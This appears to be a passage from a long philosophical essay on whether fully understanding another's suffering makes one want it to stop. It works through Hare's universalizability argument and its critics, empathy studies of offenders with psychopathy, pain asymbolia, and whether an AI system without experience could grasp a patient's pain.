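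The criterion also wouldn't remove every odd influence on people's desires. In Small and Loewenstein's experiment, participants had no vivid information for it to exclude. They knew only that the charity had already chosen a family, which was true, and if the result holds, knowing this was enough to make them give more. Someone who thinks this knowledge shouldn't affect a donation needs a reason that has nothing to do with vividness.

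Both of Irene's booklets meet the criterion, because each accurately conveys what part of the operation is like, and once she has read both she has no more to learn from either. If she wants the operation when she thinks about the bus stop and doesn't want it when she thinks about the ice pack, she can't use the criterion to decide which desire to trust. A subjectivist could say that having the operation is neither better nor worse for her than leaving the knee alone. That may be true if she is evenly torn. But she might have asked for the booklets because she thought there was an answer, and if there is one, she will have to decide how much six bad weeks matter to find it.

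## The argument that fully representing suffering entails wanting it to stop

Irene will live with the results of her own decision about her knee, but in many other choices one person decides and someone else suffers. The English philosopher R. M. Hare argued that full knowledge of that suffering would give the person deciding a preference as strong as the sufferer's own.

The Japanese army captured Hare at Singapore in 1942, and he spent eight months as a forced labourer on the railway from Siam to Burma. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he imagines being an interpreter who tries to persuade a camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work on the railway. He asks the commander to visualise what each choice will bring about, and after that, he writes, "I can only leave him to choose".

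In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare made a much stronger claim than Brandt, who had accepted that some desires would survive vivid reflection. Hare argued that a commander who fully represented the prisoners' suffering would have to acquire a preference, as strong as theirs, about what should happen to him if he were in their place. If the commander then asked what he morally ought to do, he would have to count that preference on the same terms as his wish to finish the railway. Hare allowed no exceptions because he thought that anyone without the preference had not yet represented the suffering fully.

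### The steps of the argument

Hare's main example is milder. A motorist wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist would rather nobody moved it. As Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, explains, the argument combines a view about moral judgements with a view about knowledge. It runs roughly like this:

1. If the motorist sincerely judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he wants to move it. Hare calls moral judgements prescriptive for this reason.
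2. The judgement must also apply to every situation exactly like this one, whoever occupies which role. This is universalizability. In one such situation, which is imaginary, the motorist is the cyclist, with the cyclist's character and wishes, and someone else wants to move his bicycle.
3. A rational choice takes account of the relevant facts, including how moving the bicycle would affect the cyclist.
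4. To know this, the motorist has to represent what it would be like for him to be in the cyclist's position.
5. If he represents it fully, he acquires a preference, as strong as the cyclist's, that nobody should move the bicycle if he were the cyclist.
6. He now has two opposed preferences about the imaginary situation, one from step 2 and one from step 5. The stronger one wins, as it would if the bicycle were his own and he had to choose between moving it and parking somewhere else.

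The motorist therefore concludes that he ought to move the bicycle only if his desire to park is stronger than the cyclist's desire to have it left alone. Preference utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, gives the same answer.

In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), Hare had already claimed that universalizability gives this result. He said that "no judgment will be acceptable to us which does not do the best" for all the parties together, because a universal judgement also applies to similar situations in which we occupy each of the other positions. But people can universalize some terrible judgements. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare had admitted that a fanatic, such as a sincere Nazi, might accept that others should treat him just as badly if he were one of his victims. Step 5 is meant to address this problem. A Nazi who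 knew what the treatment was like would already want not to undergo it in the victim's place, and he would have to weigh his ideal against that preference.

Step 5 relies on a principle that Allan Gibbard named conditional reflection:

*Whoever fully knows what they would prefer in a hypothetical situation now has a preference about that situation, in the same direction and of the same strength.*

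Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is someone who dislikes opera and imagines being a person who loves it. The opera-hater knows that, as that person, they would want to hear *Rigoletto*. They need not start wanting to hear it themselves. But if Hare is right, they do now want *Rigoletto* to be playing in the imaginary case where they are that person.

Hare thinks the motorist has to learn what the cyclist wants in ordinary ways, by asking or by comparing the cyclist with himself, rather than by imagining it. He calls imagination "a very common source of error". Hare claims that once the motorist has the information, knowing what it would be like to be the cyclist consists partly in representing it correctly, which includes having the preference. If this is true, vividness adds a motive to the facts, and the motive is part of representing them correctly rather than a side effect of picturing them.

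### The word "I"

It isn't obvious why knowing what I would want in some situation should make me want anything now. Hare's explanation is that "I" is "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". If I think of a man who is about to go to the dentist as myself, according to Hare, I already want him not to suffer. Hare adds that people can say they will want not to be whipped, but they aren't really thinking about what it would be like unless they now have some desire to avoid it.

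Rønnow-Rasmussen gives two reasons to doubt this account. One is that Hare had explained prescribing as telling someone to make something the case, but a person who says "If I were in that situation, I would want it to stop" is not telling anyone to do anything. Hare had accepted a similar point about "good": someone who says "If this is good, we should buy more" has not recommended it. Hare therefore needs another sense in which "I" is prescriptive, which he does not explain.

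The other reason is that people can separate the two parts of the supposed meaning of "I". Hare himself had said that speakers can take a word that expresses approval and start using it only to describe. They could likewise use "I" to pick out a person without endorsing what that person wants. Someone could then know exactly what was going to happen to the person in the dentist's chair, and know who that person was, and still not care.

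This second objection seems right to me in the case of ordinary speech, where no special usage is needed.

A severely depressed person may understand the word "I", know that they will be in pain tomorrow, and hardly mind. Most people dread the dentist because they care about themselves, and a person can understand "I" without having that concern.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, suggests instead treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality for people who are ideally "self-integrated and self-confident". This is more plausible, but it changes the argument. The depressed person would then be irrational rather than ignorant. Full knowledge of suffering, even one's own, would no longer guarantee any preference about it.

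### Whether knowing requires representing

Step 4 is also open to doubt. The camp commander could know each prisoner's temperature, how many of them can't stand and how many will probably die if sent out to work. He could predict what they will say and do. He would then know a great deal about their suffering in the ordinary sense, as the surgeon does about injuries, even if he had never put himself in their place.

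Hare limits his claim to "the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". If nobody counts as knowing in this sense without having the matching preference, the commander can't be a counterexample. But Hare then has to show why a rational choice requires this kind of knowledge, when the commander's ordinary knowledge already lets him predict the effects of every order he might give. The requirement of due weight had a similar defect.

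Hare's argument is stronger for suffering than for preferences in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished suffering from pain, which people may not mind if it is slight or if they have had a lobotomy. Suffering includes a desire to escape, so anyone who represents a prisoner's suffering accurately must represent the prisoner as wanting it to stop. But representing a desire is different from having it, since a biographer can describe Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo in great detail and still be glad that he lost.

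The demand for equal strength makes it harder to count as fully knowing what suffering is like. In the experiments on torture, people who were comfortable seem to have underestimated pains of a kind they had probably felt before. By Hare's standard, they did not fully know what those pains were like. Hardly anyone may ever fully know what a stranger's pain is like. If so, the argument describes a being with powers of imagination that people lack. Hare accepted this, and used an imaginary archangel to show how perfect moral thinking would go.

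### Imagining being Napoleon

The biographer might reply that he has only imagined Napoleon's wish from outside. Hare wants him to imagine that he himself is Napoleon. In 1965, C. C. W. Taylor separated three things that people might mean by this:

- imagining that one is somebody else;
- imagining what one would feel oneself in the other person's situation;
- imagining what the other person feels.

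Hare's argument requires people to imagine having another person's wishes as well as being in that person's position. A motorist who doesn't care about bicycles can imagine standing where the cyclist stands while keeping his own character, and he will find that he doesn't mind. Taylor objected that nobody can imagine being someone else, because nothing would count as a situation in which Smith was Napoleon.

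Hare replied that the name "Jones" may imply some of Jones's characteristics, so it may be contradictory to suppose that Jones has all of Napoleon's, but that "I" implies almost none. Everyone would understand a notice on a stove that read "I am hot", for example. So Jones can suppose "I am Napoleon" without contradiction. Hare added that he could consider situations in which he was a stove, a mountain or a tree, though he couldn't care what happened to him in them.

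The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it would have been more sensible to let people imagine *being* Napoleon, that is, imagine what it was like, without imagining *that they are* Napoleon. This might give the biographer mixed feelings about Waterloo, but Hare needs more than that. If the biographer judges that all men like Napoleon ought to lose, universalizability has to apply that judgement to a case in which the biographer himself loses. Otherwise, he has no preference of his own to set against that judgement.

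### Preferences that people would not endorse

Conditional reflection covers every preference a person might have, including some they would be horrified to have. Rabinowicz gives the example of a sadist. Most people know that if they had a sadist's character, they would want to hurt others. But they do not now want others to suffer in that event, and would probably prefer to be stopped. They regard the preference as corrupt, so they can understand it without endorsing it.

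In 1990, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the example of Socrates, who is about to drink the hemlock because he thinks it is the only virtuous thing to do. His friends don't want him to, and he knows that he would object too if he were one of them. But he can say that in their place he would fail to see why drinking it was virtuous, so the objection he would have then gives him no reason to stop now.

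Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Hare does not let Socrates use this conviction. When people work out what they ought to do from the beginning, which Hare calls critical thinking, they may appeal only to logic and non-moral facts. This reply is fair, but it makes the sadist a bigger problem for Hare, because if Socrates can't appeal to virtue, nobody can dismiss the sadist's preference by saying that cruelty is wrong. Hare could try to exclude the preference as irrational under Brandt's test, but it might survive the test. Hare set aside some other preferences for the time being, such as a wish that one's neighbours not have gay sex, even in private. He still thought that a full account would count all preferences, and admitted that he did not have such an account.

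A prisoner's wish to stop working when ill is different, because nobody has to think it corrupt and most people would endorse having it. The objection therefore leaves room for a narrower principle about suffering, although someone has to decide which preferences that principle covers. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) defends a restricted argument of this general kind, which limits the moral judgements people can make but does not by itself lead to utilitarianism.

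### The teacher and the two students

Even if the narrower principle is true, step 6 may fail. Rabinowicz shows why with a three-person example. A teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. The department's secretary phones him at home to say they are waiting. It is a beautiful day and he would much rather cycle in than drive, but cycling takes longer and the students dislike waiting.

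Hare assumes that we can measure the strength of different people's preferences on one scale. Let the teacher's preference for cycling be +4, John's −3 and Mary's −2. A preference utilitarian adds these up:

*4 − 3 − 2 = −1*

The total is negative, so the teacher ought to drive.

To reach this result by Hare's method, the teacher considers three situations. In the actual one, he is himself and has a preference of +4 for cycling. He then imagines being John and acquires a preference of −3 about what should happen in that situation. He does the same for Mary and acquires a preference of −2. All three preferences are now his, and it seems he only has to add them up.

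But his preferences are about different situations. If he cycles, he gets what he wants for the actual situation, and he does not frustrate his preference about the situation in which he is John, because he isn't John. Similarly, someone may want the heating off today, a warm day in June, and also want it on if it ever snows. These preferences do not conflict, and it would be silly to add them together. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson raised this difficulty in the 1980s, and Rabinowicz calls it the no-conflict problem.

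### Carrying preferences from one situation to another

Hare has an answer when only two people are involved. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, points out that Schueler overlooked step 2. If the teacher judges that he ought to cycle, he must want the same thing to happen in the situation where he is John. He then has preferences of +4 and −3 about that one situation, and they do conflict. If only John is waiting, the +4 preference outweighs the −3 and the teacher cycles, as a utilitarian would recommend.

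Rabinowicz calls this move extrapolation, and it fails once Mary's preference must also be counted. The teacher's +4 outweighs John's −3 in one imaginary situation and Mary's −2 in the other. He never weighs it against both together, so he cycles, although the total is −1. He could also keep thirty students waiting in the rain, each with a preference of −3, because his +4 outweighs each of theirs separately. Likewise, a commander who wanted the railway finished slightly more than any one prisoner wanted to rest could send the whole camp out to work.

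Persson proposed that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three situations is the actual one. If he treats them as equally likely, the expected value of cycling for him is:

*⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × (−3) + ⅓ × (−2) = −⅓*

The teacher, reasoning as if he didn't know who he was, therefore drives. This is a veil of ignorance, a device made famous by John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. It gives the utilitarian answer however many people are waiting, but Persson saw that it fits badly with Hare's project. Hare wants people to choose with all the relevant information, and the veil makes them ignore who they are. Rabinowicz adds that if people only pretend to accept a premise, they can only pretend to accept the conclusion. The teacher could stop pretending at any moment and cycle instead.

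Hare preferred to suppose that history repeats itself, so that the same person could occupy each role in turn, or dream of doing so. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this requires a person to survive a gap in which neither their body nor their mind continues. Even then, the person's preferences would concern different occasions and would not conflict. In *Odwracanie ról. Odpowiedź na artykuł Krzysztofa Saji* (2010), a reply in Polish to Krzysztof Saja, Rabinowicz also rejects the appeal to dreams. The appeal assumes that only subjective experiences matter, a view Hare held but could not expect everyone to share.

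### Revising preferences or treating them as reasons

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried a different approach in 1996. The teacher starts with the preferences (+4, −3, −2) and needs a single preference for all three situations, since a moral judgement has to be the same for each. They suggested that he should change his preferences as little as possible, as people do when they revise their beliefs. If he measures the change by ordinary geometrical distance, he has to find the *x* that makes this sum smallest:

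*(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²*

The answer is the average, −⅓, so he drives.

However, he could measure the change by adding up how far each preference moves, without squaring the distances. This city-block method makes the total change smallest by moving all three preferences to −2. He still drives, but for a reason that no utilitarian would accept. If his wish to cycle had been +10, the city-block method would still give −2, although the sum of everyone's preferences would be +5. Minimizing change yields utilitarianism only with the right measure of distance, and Rabinowicz could not find a satisfactory reason for choosing that measure. Elstein suggests that people already average their own conflicting preferences. Perhaps they do, but whether they should treat other people's preferences the same way is the point in dispute.

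It is also unclear why preferences should change as little as possible. Someone who gives up a belief stops accepting something they took to be true, which is a reason not to give up more beliefs than necessary. As Rabinowicz notes, there is no similar reason to keep preferences, unless they are beliefs about what is valuable. If they are not, the best reason to keep changes small may be that large changes take more effort.

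Rabinowicz came to prefer a proposal by Elstein that stays closer to Hare. The teacher applies universalizability to each preference separately before making an overall judgement. His preference of −3 about being John becomes a consideration against cycling in all three situations, including the actual one. His preferences of −2 and +4 also extend to all three. He then has preferences of +4, −3 and −2 about the actual situation. These do conflict, and they add up to −1, so he drives. The thirty students' preferences can also add up against his.

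The calculation works, but the teacher needs a reason to spread the preferences. Universalizability applies to moral judgements, and a preference about being John is not a moral judgement. Elstein answers that the teacher is treating the preference as a moral reason, and that a moral reason in one situation must count in every situation exactly like it. This is true if the teacher does treat it as a moral reason, but someone who doubts that John's impatience should count for anything does not yet treat it as one, and the proposal gives that person no reason to start.

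Zeno Vendler thought the whole difficulty came from counting too many situations. In his view, someone who imagines being John imagines the actual world from John's point of view, not another possible world. The preferences of +4, −3 and −2 would then all be about the same meeting and would conflict after all.

This removes the no-conflict problem, but also the reason for accepting conditional reflection. Rabinowicz argues that people endorse what they would want in imaginary situations because they care about themselves. If the teacher only sees the world from John's point of view, the person waiting is John, and the teacher's concern for himself does not extend to John. Vendler gives the teacher a different reason to take John's preference seriously by assuming that morality is impartial between points of view. The requirement then comes from that assumption rather than from imagining the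 preference.

### From one's own pain to somebody else's

Suppose the interpreter succeeds completely, so that the commander represents what it is like to lay track with a fever. If he cares about himself as much as most people do, he now strongly wants not to go out to work if he is ever that prisoner. He can have this preference and still send the prisoner out, because picturing the prisoner's suffering doesn't make him the prisoner.

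Elstein, who defends Hare, thinks it would be absurd if anyone who understood what a preference was had to become a utilitarian. Hare avoids this implication because his argument also depends on universalizability, which applies only to people who are making moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted that people can escape the argument by refusing to make moral judgements. The commander could say that he wants the railway finished and has no opinion about whether he ought to send the men, and vivid knowledge of their suffering would not show that he was mistaken.

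The commander might also make a moral judgement and refuse to universalize it. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that the meaning of "ought" prevents this, since a person can intelligibly give a reason that refers to a particular individual, such as that an act will benefit *him*. Many people would think this a poor moral reason, but they would be relying on a view about fairness that the commander could lack even if he understood everything about the prisoners' fever.

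A further premise, such as that anyone's suffering is a reason to relieve it, would extend his preference to the prisoners. This is close to the principle about relieving pain that Smith considered. A commander who accepted the premise would have a reason to keep the men in camp as soon as he knew they were suffering, even if he pictured their suffering badly. Representing it fully could still help him judge how bad the work was for them, and so how much their suffering should count against finishing the railway.

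## Whether one can understand suffering and remain unmoved

Hare needed the word "ought" to get from what the commander wants for himself to how he treats the prisoners. A simpler question is whether the commander, without making any moral judgement, could picture the sick men on the railway, understand what a day's work will be like for them, and not mind. Some philosophers think he couldn't, because anyone who seems to understand suffering and doesn't care must have missed part of it.

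*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* defines cognitive empathy as correctly identifying and understanding what other people feel, and affective empathy as sharing those feelings. A nurse who can tell from a patient's voice that he is frightened has cognitive empathy. If her own stomach tightens, she has affective empathy too.

Someone who shares another person's fear may still not want to help. Sometimes she mainly wants her own discomfort to end, and she can achieve that by leaving the room. Psychologists call this personal distress. Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for the other person. *Empathy vs Compassion* (Bollen and Marshall, 2024) describes a compassionate person as attending mostly or entirely to the other creature and typically wanting to relieve its pain. Sympathy also doesn't have to feel like the suffering it responds to. *Compassionate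 Moral Realism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cites several studies in which the emotions that led people to relieve suffering were often slightly pleasant.

### The torturer

A skilled torturer needs cognitive empathy. He has to know which threat will frighten a prisoner most, and when the pain is bad enough to make her talk but not so bad that she will say anything to end it. He understands a good deal about how she feels, yet he doesn't want the pain to stop until she answers.

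One could reply that he only predicts her behaviour and does not really grasp what the pain is like. This may be true of many torturers, and the experiments on judging interrogation methods suggest that people underestimate pain when they are comfortable. But suppose an interrogator was tortured as a young man, still wakes at night remembering it, and chooses the same method because he remembers how bad it was. If his memory is too faint to count as full understanding, the prisoner will probably not fully understand her own torture thirty years later either.

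A sadist's cruelty is even harder to explain by ignorance. He enjoys his victim's pain because she hates it, and he would be disappointed to learn that someone had given her an anaesthetic. His pleasure therefore depends on recognising that she hates the pain, which is the part of suffering that is supposed to make people want to end it.

These torturers are imaginary, and someone might doubt that a mind could work like this. Research on psychopathy gives some idea of whether it could.

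### Offenders who are asked to empathise

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotions and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. It affects about 1% of people and 10% of male prisoners, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). Researchers usually measure it with a checklist named after the psychologist Robert Hare, not the philosopher. Each of the twenty items is worth up to two points, and the common threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. On a popular view, people with psychopathy know perfectly well what others feel but don't share those feelings. If so, they may be real examples of people who understand suffering and remain unmoved.

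In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the three stages. The researchers first asked participants to watch short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, as they would watch a favourite film. They then replayed the clips and asked participants to really try to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, they touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find which brain regions responded to the real experience.

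During free viewing, those regions were less active in the offenders than in the control group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert's team concluded that people with psychopathy can empathise but are less inclined to do so spontaneously.

This seems to support the philosophers who blame indifference on incomplete understanding, since the offenders apparently weren't representing the other person's pain as well as they could. But the experiment didn't test whether they cared more once they tried. An offender could share the actor's pain while watching a clip and still have no wish to spare anyone. The sample was also small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference that remained during the second viewing.

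The meaning of the brain activity is also uncertain. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, say it is unresolved whether feeling pain and seeing someone else's pain involve the same brain processes. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, point out that Meffert's offenders might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without themselves feeling more.

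Shane and Groat ran a similar experiment with 67 people who had criminal records, 15 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. Participants looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures and either viewed them naturally or tried to strengthen or weaken their emotional response. The high scorers responded less than the others when they viewed the pictures naturally. When they tried to feel more, activity increased in several brain regions associated with emotion, as it did in the other groups, and their ratings of their own emotions matched the scans. This makes it more likely that people with psychopathy can feel something when they try. But strengthening one's own reaction to an unpleasant picture may produce only personal distress.

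Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, compared brain responses to imagining one's own pain and another person's. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The prisoners imagined the accidents happening to themselves in some blocks of pictures and to someone else in others. When the 37 prisoners who scored high on psychopathy imagined their own pain, regions involved in responding to pain were active, some of them more so than in low scorers. When they imagined another person's pain, many of the same regions responded less than in low scorers.

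In this study, asking prisoners to imagine someone else in pain did not bring their responses up to normal, which limits what one can conclude from Meffert's experiment. But the instructions differed, because Meffert's team asked participants to try to feel what another person felt, and people can imagine an accident happening to a stranger without doing that.

The prisoners in Decety's experiment come closer to being a counterexample. They seem able to imagine their own crushed finger well enough, and they presumably know that other people's fingers hurt too. The scans can't show whether they understand what the stranger feels and don't care, or never apply what they know about their own pain to the stranger and so don't fully represent the stranger's pain.

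The high scorers also had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with expecting rewards, when they imagined someone else in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that the high scorers may have found imagining this pain pleasurable, as a sadist does. However, this activity correlated only weakly (0.21) with the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy, which would account for less than 5% of the variation. Studies do not even consistently find a reduced response to others' pain. Nummenmaa et al. (2021) found that violent offenders with psychopathy responded more strongly to scenes of violence in several regions, including the insula and cingulate cortex, which researchers often associate with empathy.

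Behavioural tests and questionnaires give a clearer picture of how well people with psychopathy understand others. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with more psychopathic traits scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, which combined 42 studies, also found that people with more of these traits were worse at working out what others were thinking or feeling. Their understanding is somewhat worse on average, so the popular view that it is intact is too simple.

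But a difference of 0.22 is small. If scores follow a normal distribution, about four in ten people in the more psychopathic groups have better cognitive empathy than the average person in the comparison groups. Poor understanding can't easily explain why these people don't care. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* similarly found, using questionnaires, that prisoners with more of the callous and manipulative traits reported less concern for others but not less of a tendency to take their point of view. People may overrate how well they understand others, though, and understanding that someone is in pain is not the same as knowing what the pain is like.

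### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people say they feel pain but don't mind it. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their report that she "never attempts to avoid the investigator". *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about thirty reported cases, including six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. All six could identify a stimulus as painful.

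On Hare's distinction between pain and suffering, suffering includes a desire to escape. These patients have no desire to escape their pain, so they aren't suffering, and their indifference to it isn't a case of understanding suffering and remaining unmoved. They may know where a pain is and how sharp it is while missing what makes it bad for other people, even though they seem to know exactly what pain is like. Someone who had been like this since birth might see a man scream over a burnt hand, remember her own burns and wonder why he was making such a fuss, because she would know only part of what his pain was like.

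Berthier's patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. A raised fist doesn't hurt, so another possible interpretation of the condition is that these patients had stopped caring what happened to their bodies. If so, pain might feel just as unpleasant to them as it always had and still not move them. That would be a much better counterexample, because nothing would be missing from the feeling.

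The evidence is too thin to show which interpretation is right. Schilder and Stengel's patient also had aphasia, which affects language, so she would have had trouble explaining what she felt. One explanation of asymbolia is that damage to the insula disconnects the sensation of pain from the emotional response to it. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study has replicated Berthier's finding of asymbolia after insula damage. It describes a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions involved in emotion, and was still aware of pain as an emotional experience.

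### Defining indifference as ignorance

In each of these cases, one can say that the indifferent person's representation of suffering is incomplete. The interrogator's memory has faded, the prisoners don't apply their own experience to strangers, and the patients lack the unpleasantness. Some of this may well be true. But if the only evidence that something is missing is that the person doesn't care, the claim has turned into a definition:

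*A person fully represents another's suffering only if the person wants it to stop.*

If understanding suffering is defined to include being moved by it, no torturer could be a counterexample, however much he knew, so we learn nothing about torturers from the definition. Someone could prove in the same way that everyone who really understands opera loves it, by refusing to count anyone who doesn't. The definition also makes a vividness requirement useless for testing people's desires, because anyone who lacked the right desire would automatically fail it.

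Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, sees a similar danger in traditional attempts to show that callous people are making an error. The grounds offered will probably "seem invented just for that purpose" to anyone who doubts morality. Atiq tries to rely only on claims about knowledge that philosophers have reasons outside ethics to accept.

To test whether someone can understand suffering and remain unmoved, a researcher would need a measure of how well they represent another person's pain that doesn't depend on what they want to happen to that person. One could adapt the method Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) used in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*. Cues told participants how strong an electric shock would be and whether it would go to them or to the experimenter, and participants rated the pain of each shock. People who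 don't normally feel pain when they see others in pain tended to rate their own shocks as worse than the experimenter's, even with identical cues, while people who do feel it gave more similar ratings.

Suppose a researcher gave each participant a range of shocks, asked which one hurt as much as a shock somebody else had just received, and compared the answers with that person's ratings. To do well, participants would have to relate the other person's pain to pains they had felt themselves, but they wouldn't need to be kind. The researcher could then see whether any of the most accurate participants were happy to let the shocks continue. If a large study found no such people, that would be evidence that understanding pain leads people to want it to stop.

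Such a test would have limits. Two people may use a rating scale differently, and matching a brief shock is much easier than grasping what it's like to lay track with a fever. People might also match a shock's strength without dwelling on how it feels. But the test could at least show that the claim was false, which is impossible under the definition.

### Whether the feeling contains a reason

Atiq's own argument is probably the best case for thinking that a full grasp of suffering has to move people. It relies on knowledge by acquaintance, which is knowledge of something through direct awareness of it. Someone with a headache knows the ache this way, without needing to form any belief about it. Atiq takes suffering to consist of a pain and a felt aversion to that pain, both of which the sufferer knows by acquaintance.

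Suppose that Ann could be directly aware of Ben's headache, including his aversion to it. Atiq argues that nothing in the feeling would mark it as Ben's, because people with headaches feel the ache and the wish to be rid of it, but nothing that identifies whose they are. So Ann would experience the aversion as her own, and she would be averse to Ben's pain. Atiq discusses the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected by a band of tissue. In one recording, Krista reports that her sister has a headache, and immediately afterwards both girls cry out.

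If this is right, wanting the pain to stop is part of what there is to know about suffering. Someone who feels no aversion to it has missed something, and we can say so without first assuming that everyone ought to care. Unlike Hare, Atiq doesn't need to give the word "I" a special meaning.

The weakness is that Ann now has a headache she wants to stop, and she could stop it either by curing Ben or by cutting the connection between them. Atiq concludes that she has to help Ben only if she wants to go on knowing his pain directly, her aversion to the pain is stronger than her other desires, and she takes the necessary means to her ends. Atiq thinks that people who help when they could look away show intellectual courage, much like people who resist wishful thinking. But someone who looks away after finding out how bad a pain is need not be deceiving themselves, since they may remember it well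 and just not want to feel it any longer.

Atiq also accepts that nobody is directly acquainted with another person's suffering, and thinks that empathic distress only approximates such acquaintance. If so, even the kindest nurse lacks it, as the torturer does. The nurse may come closer to it than the torturer, but the interrogator who was once tortured might come closer still.

In *Compassionate Moral Realism*, Colin Marshall tries to connect the feeling more closely to the other creature. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines two people, Rahman and Rupert, who find a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, and he wants to help, while Rupert watches with cool curiosity. Marshall argues that only Rahman is in touch with the wombat's pain. He draws on a theory that pains are like commands. The wombat's pain is like a command to change the state of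 its foot, and Rahman's is like a command to change the state of that same foot.

Marshall considers a third person, Ruphurt, who sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his own healthy leg, as if the trap had caught him. He has an extreme case of personal distress, and he isn't moved to help. Marshall says Ruphurt is worse informed than Rahman because his pain is not part of how he represents the wombat. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is hard to justify, since Ruphurt could also believe that this is how the trap feels to the wombat. He would then seem to know more about its pain than Rahman does, and he could take a painkiller and walk on.

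The comparison with commands suggests why someone could understand suffering and remain unmoved. A recruit who overhears a sergeant order another platoon to march understands the order perfectly but stays where he is, because the sergeant wasn't talking to him. If the wombat's pain is a command to the wombat, Ruphurt can understand it without having to obey it. Rahman has a command of his own because he cares about the wombat, and Marshall still has to show that caring is part of understanding.

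People often recognise that others have a reason to do something without wanting them to do it. A chess player may see that her opponent has a good reason to move his queen and hope that he doesn't see it. Similarly, a torturer expects his victim to talk because he understands that she has a strong reason to make the pain stop.

One could answer that pain differs from chess because pain may be bad because of how it feels, whereas the opponent's reason depends on his wanting to win. Some philosophers think asymbolia shows otherwise. They argue that if pain isn't bad when people don't dislike it, then it is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, replies that this doesn't follow, and that pain may still be bad because of how it feels. If so, anyone who fully grasps how the prisoner feels is aware of something bad, and perhaps everyone has a reason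 to prevent it.

That is the most persuasive version of the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone who understands suffering must be moved by it. The severely depressed person who hardly minds tomorrow's pain may still know it will be bad. Similarly, the interrogator could accept that the prisoner's pain is bad and carry on because he wants the names. He would be ignoring a reason to stop, even though he might know better than almost anyone what she was going through.

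## Whether a system without experience could meet the test

The interrogator has felt the kind of pain he inflicts. An AI system can have far more information about pain than he does but may never have felt any. Suppose Irene has had her knee replaced, and a program that feels nothing decides which patient on her ward the night nurse should visit next. At three in the morning, it puts Irene fourth in the queue. The program reads the charts and monitors a microphone by each bed. Its designers trained it on millions of pages by people in pain, including the two booklets that Irene read.

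### The argument from lack of experience

There is a short argument that the program's preferences about Irene could never pass a full-information test that requires vividness:

1. To meet the test, the program has to grasp what Irene's pain is like for her, and not only know that she has it.
2. Nobody can grasp this without having felt pain, or imagining it with the help of similar experiences.
3. The program has had no experiences.

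The philosopher Carissa Véliz defends the second premise in *Moral zombies* (2021), where she imagines beings who behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Véliz thinks algorithms are a little like them, and that neither can be moral agents, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires "experiential knowledge of pain". It need not be the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, but they must have felt some pain themselves. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) makes a stricter claim, that the true meaning of suffering will always be inaccessible to anything without a central nervous system. The argument doesn't need this claim, which is harder to defend because it requires a reason why only a nervous system could make that meaning accessible.

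The third premise is true of the program by stipulation, but there is no agreed way to check it for a real system. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests asking the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A system with no such states couldn't be in pain even if it were conscious, so one could accept the premise about pain without a theory of consciousness.

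### What the program can do without feeling

The first premise depends on what "vivid" means. If it means attention, the program seems to qualify, because it uses Irene's chart when it orders the queue, and the chart can affect the result. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, deny that AI systems can attend to patients in the way that matters, and call empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both". They think AI systems lack the wish to help that makes a good doctor notice what is important to a patient, and so could only help by accident. Their argument does not depend on feeling, and they say that the person giving empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular felt experience.

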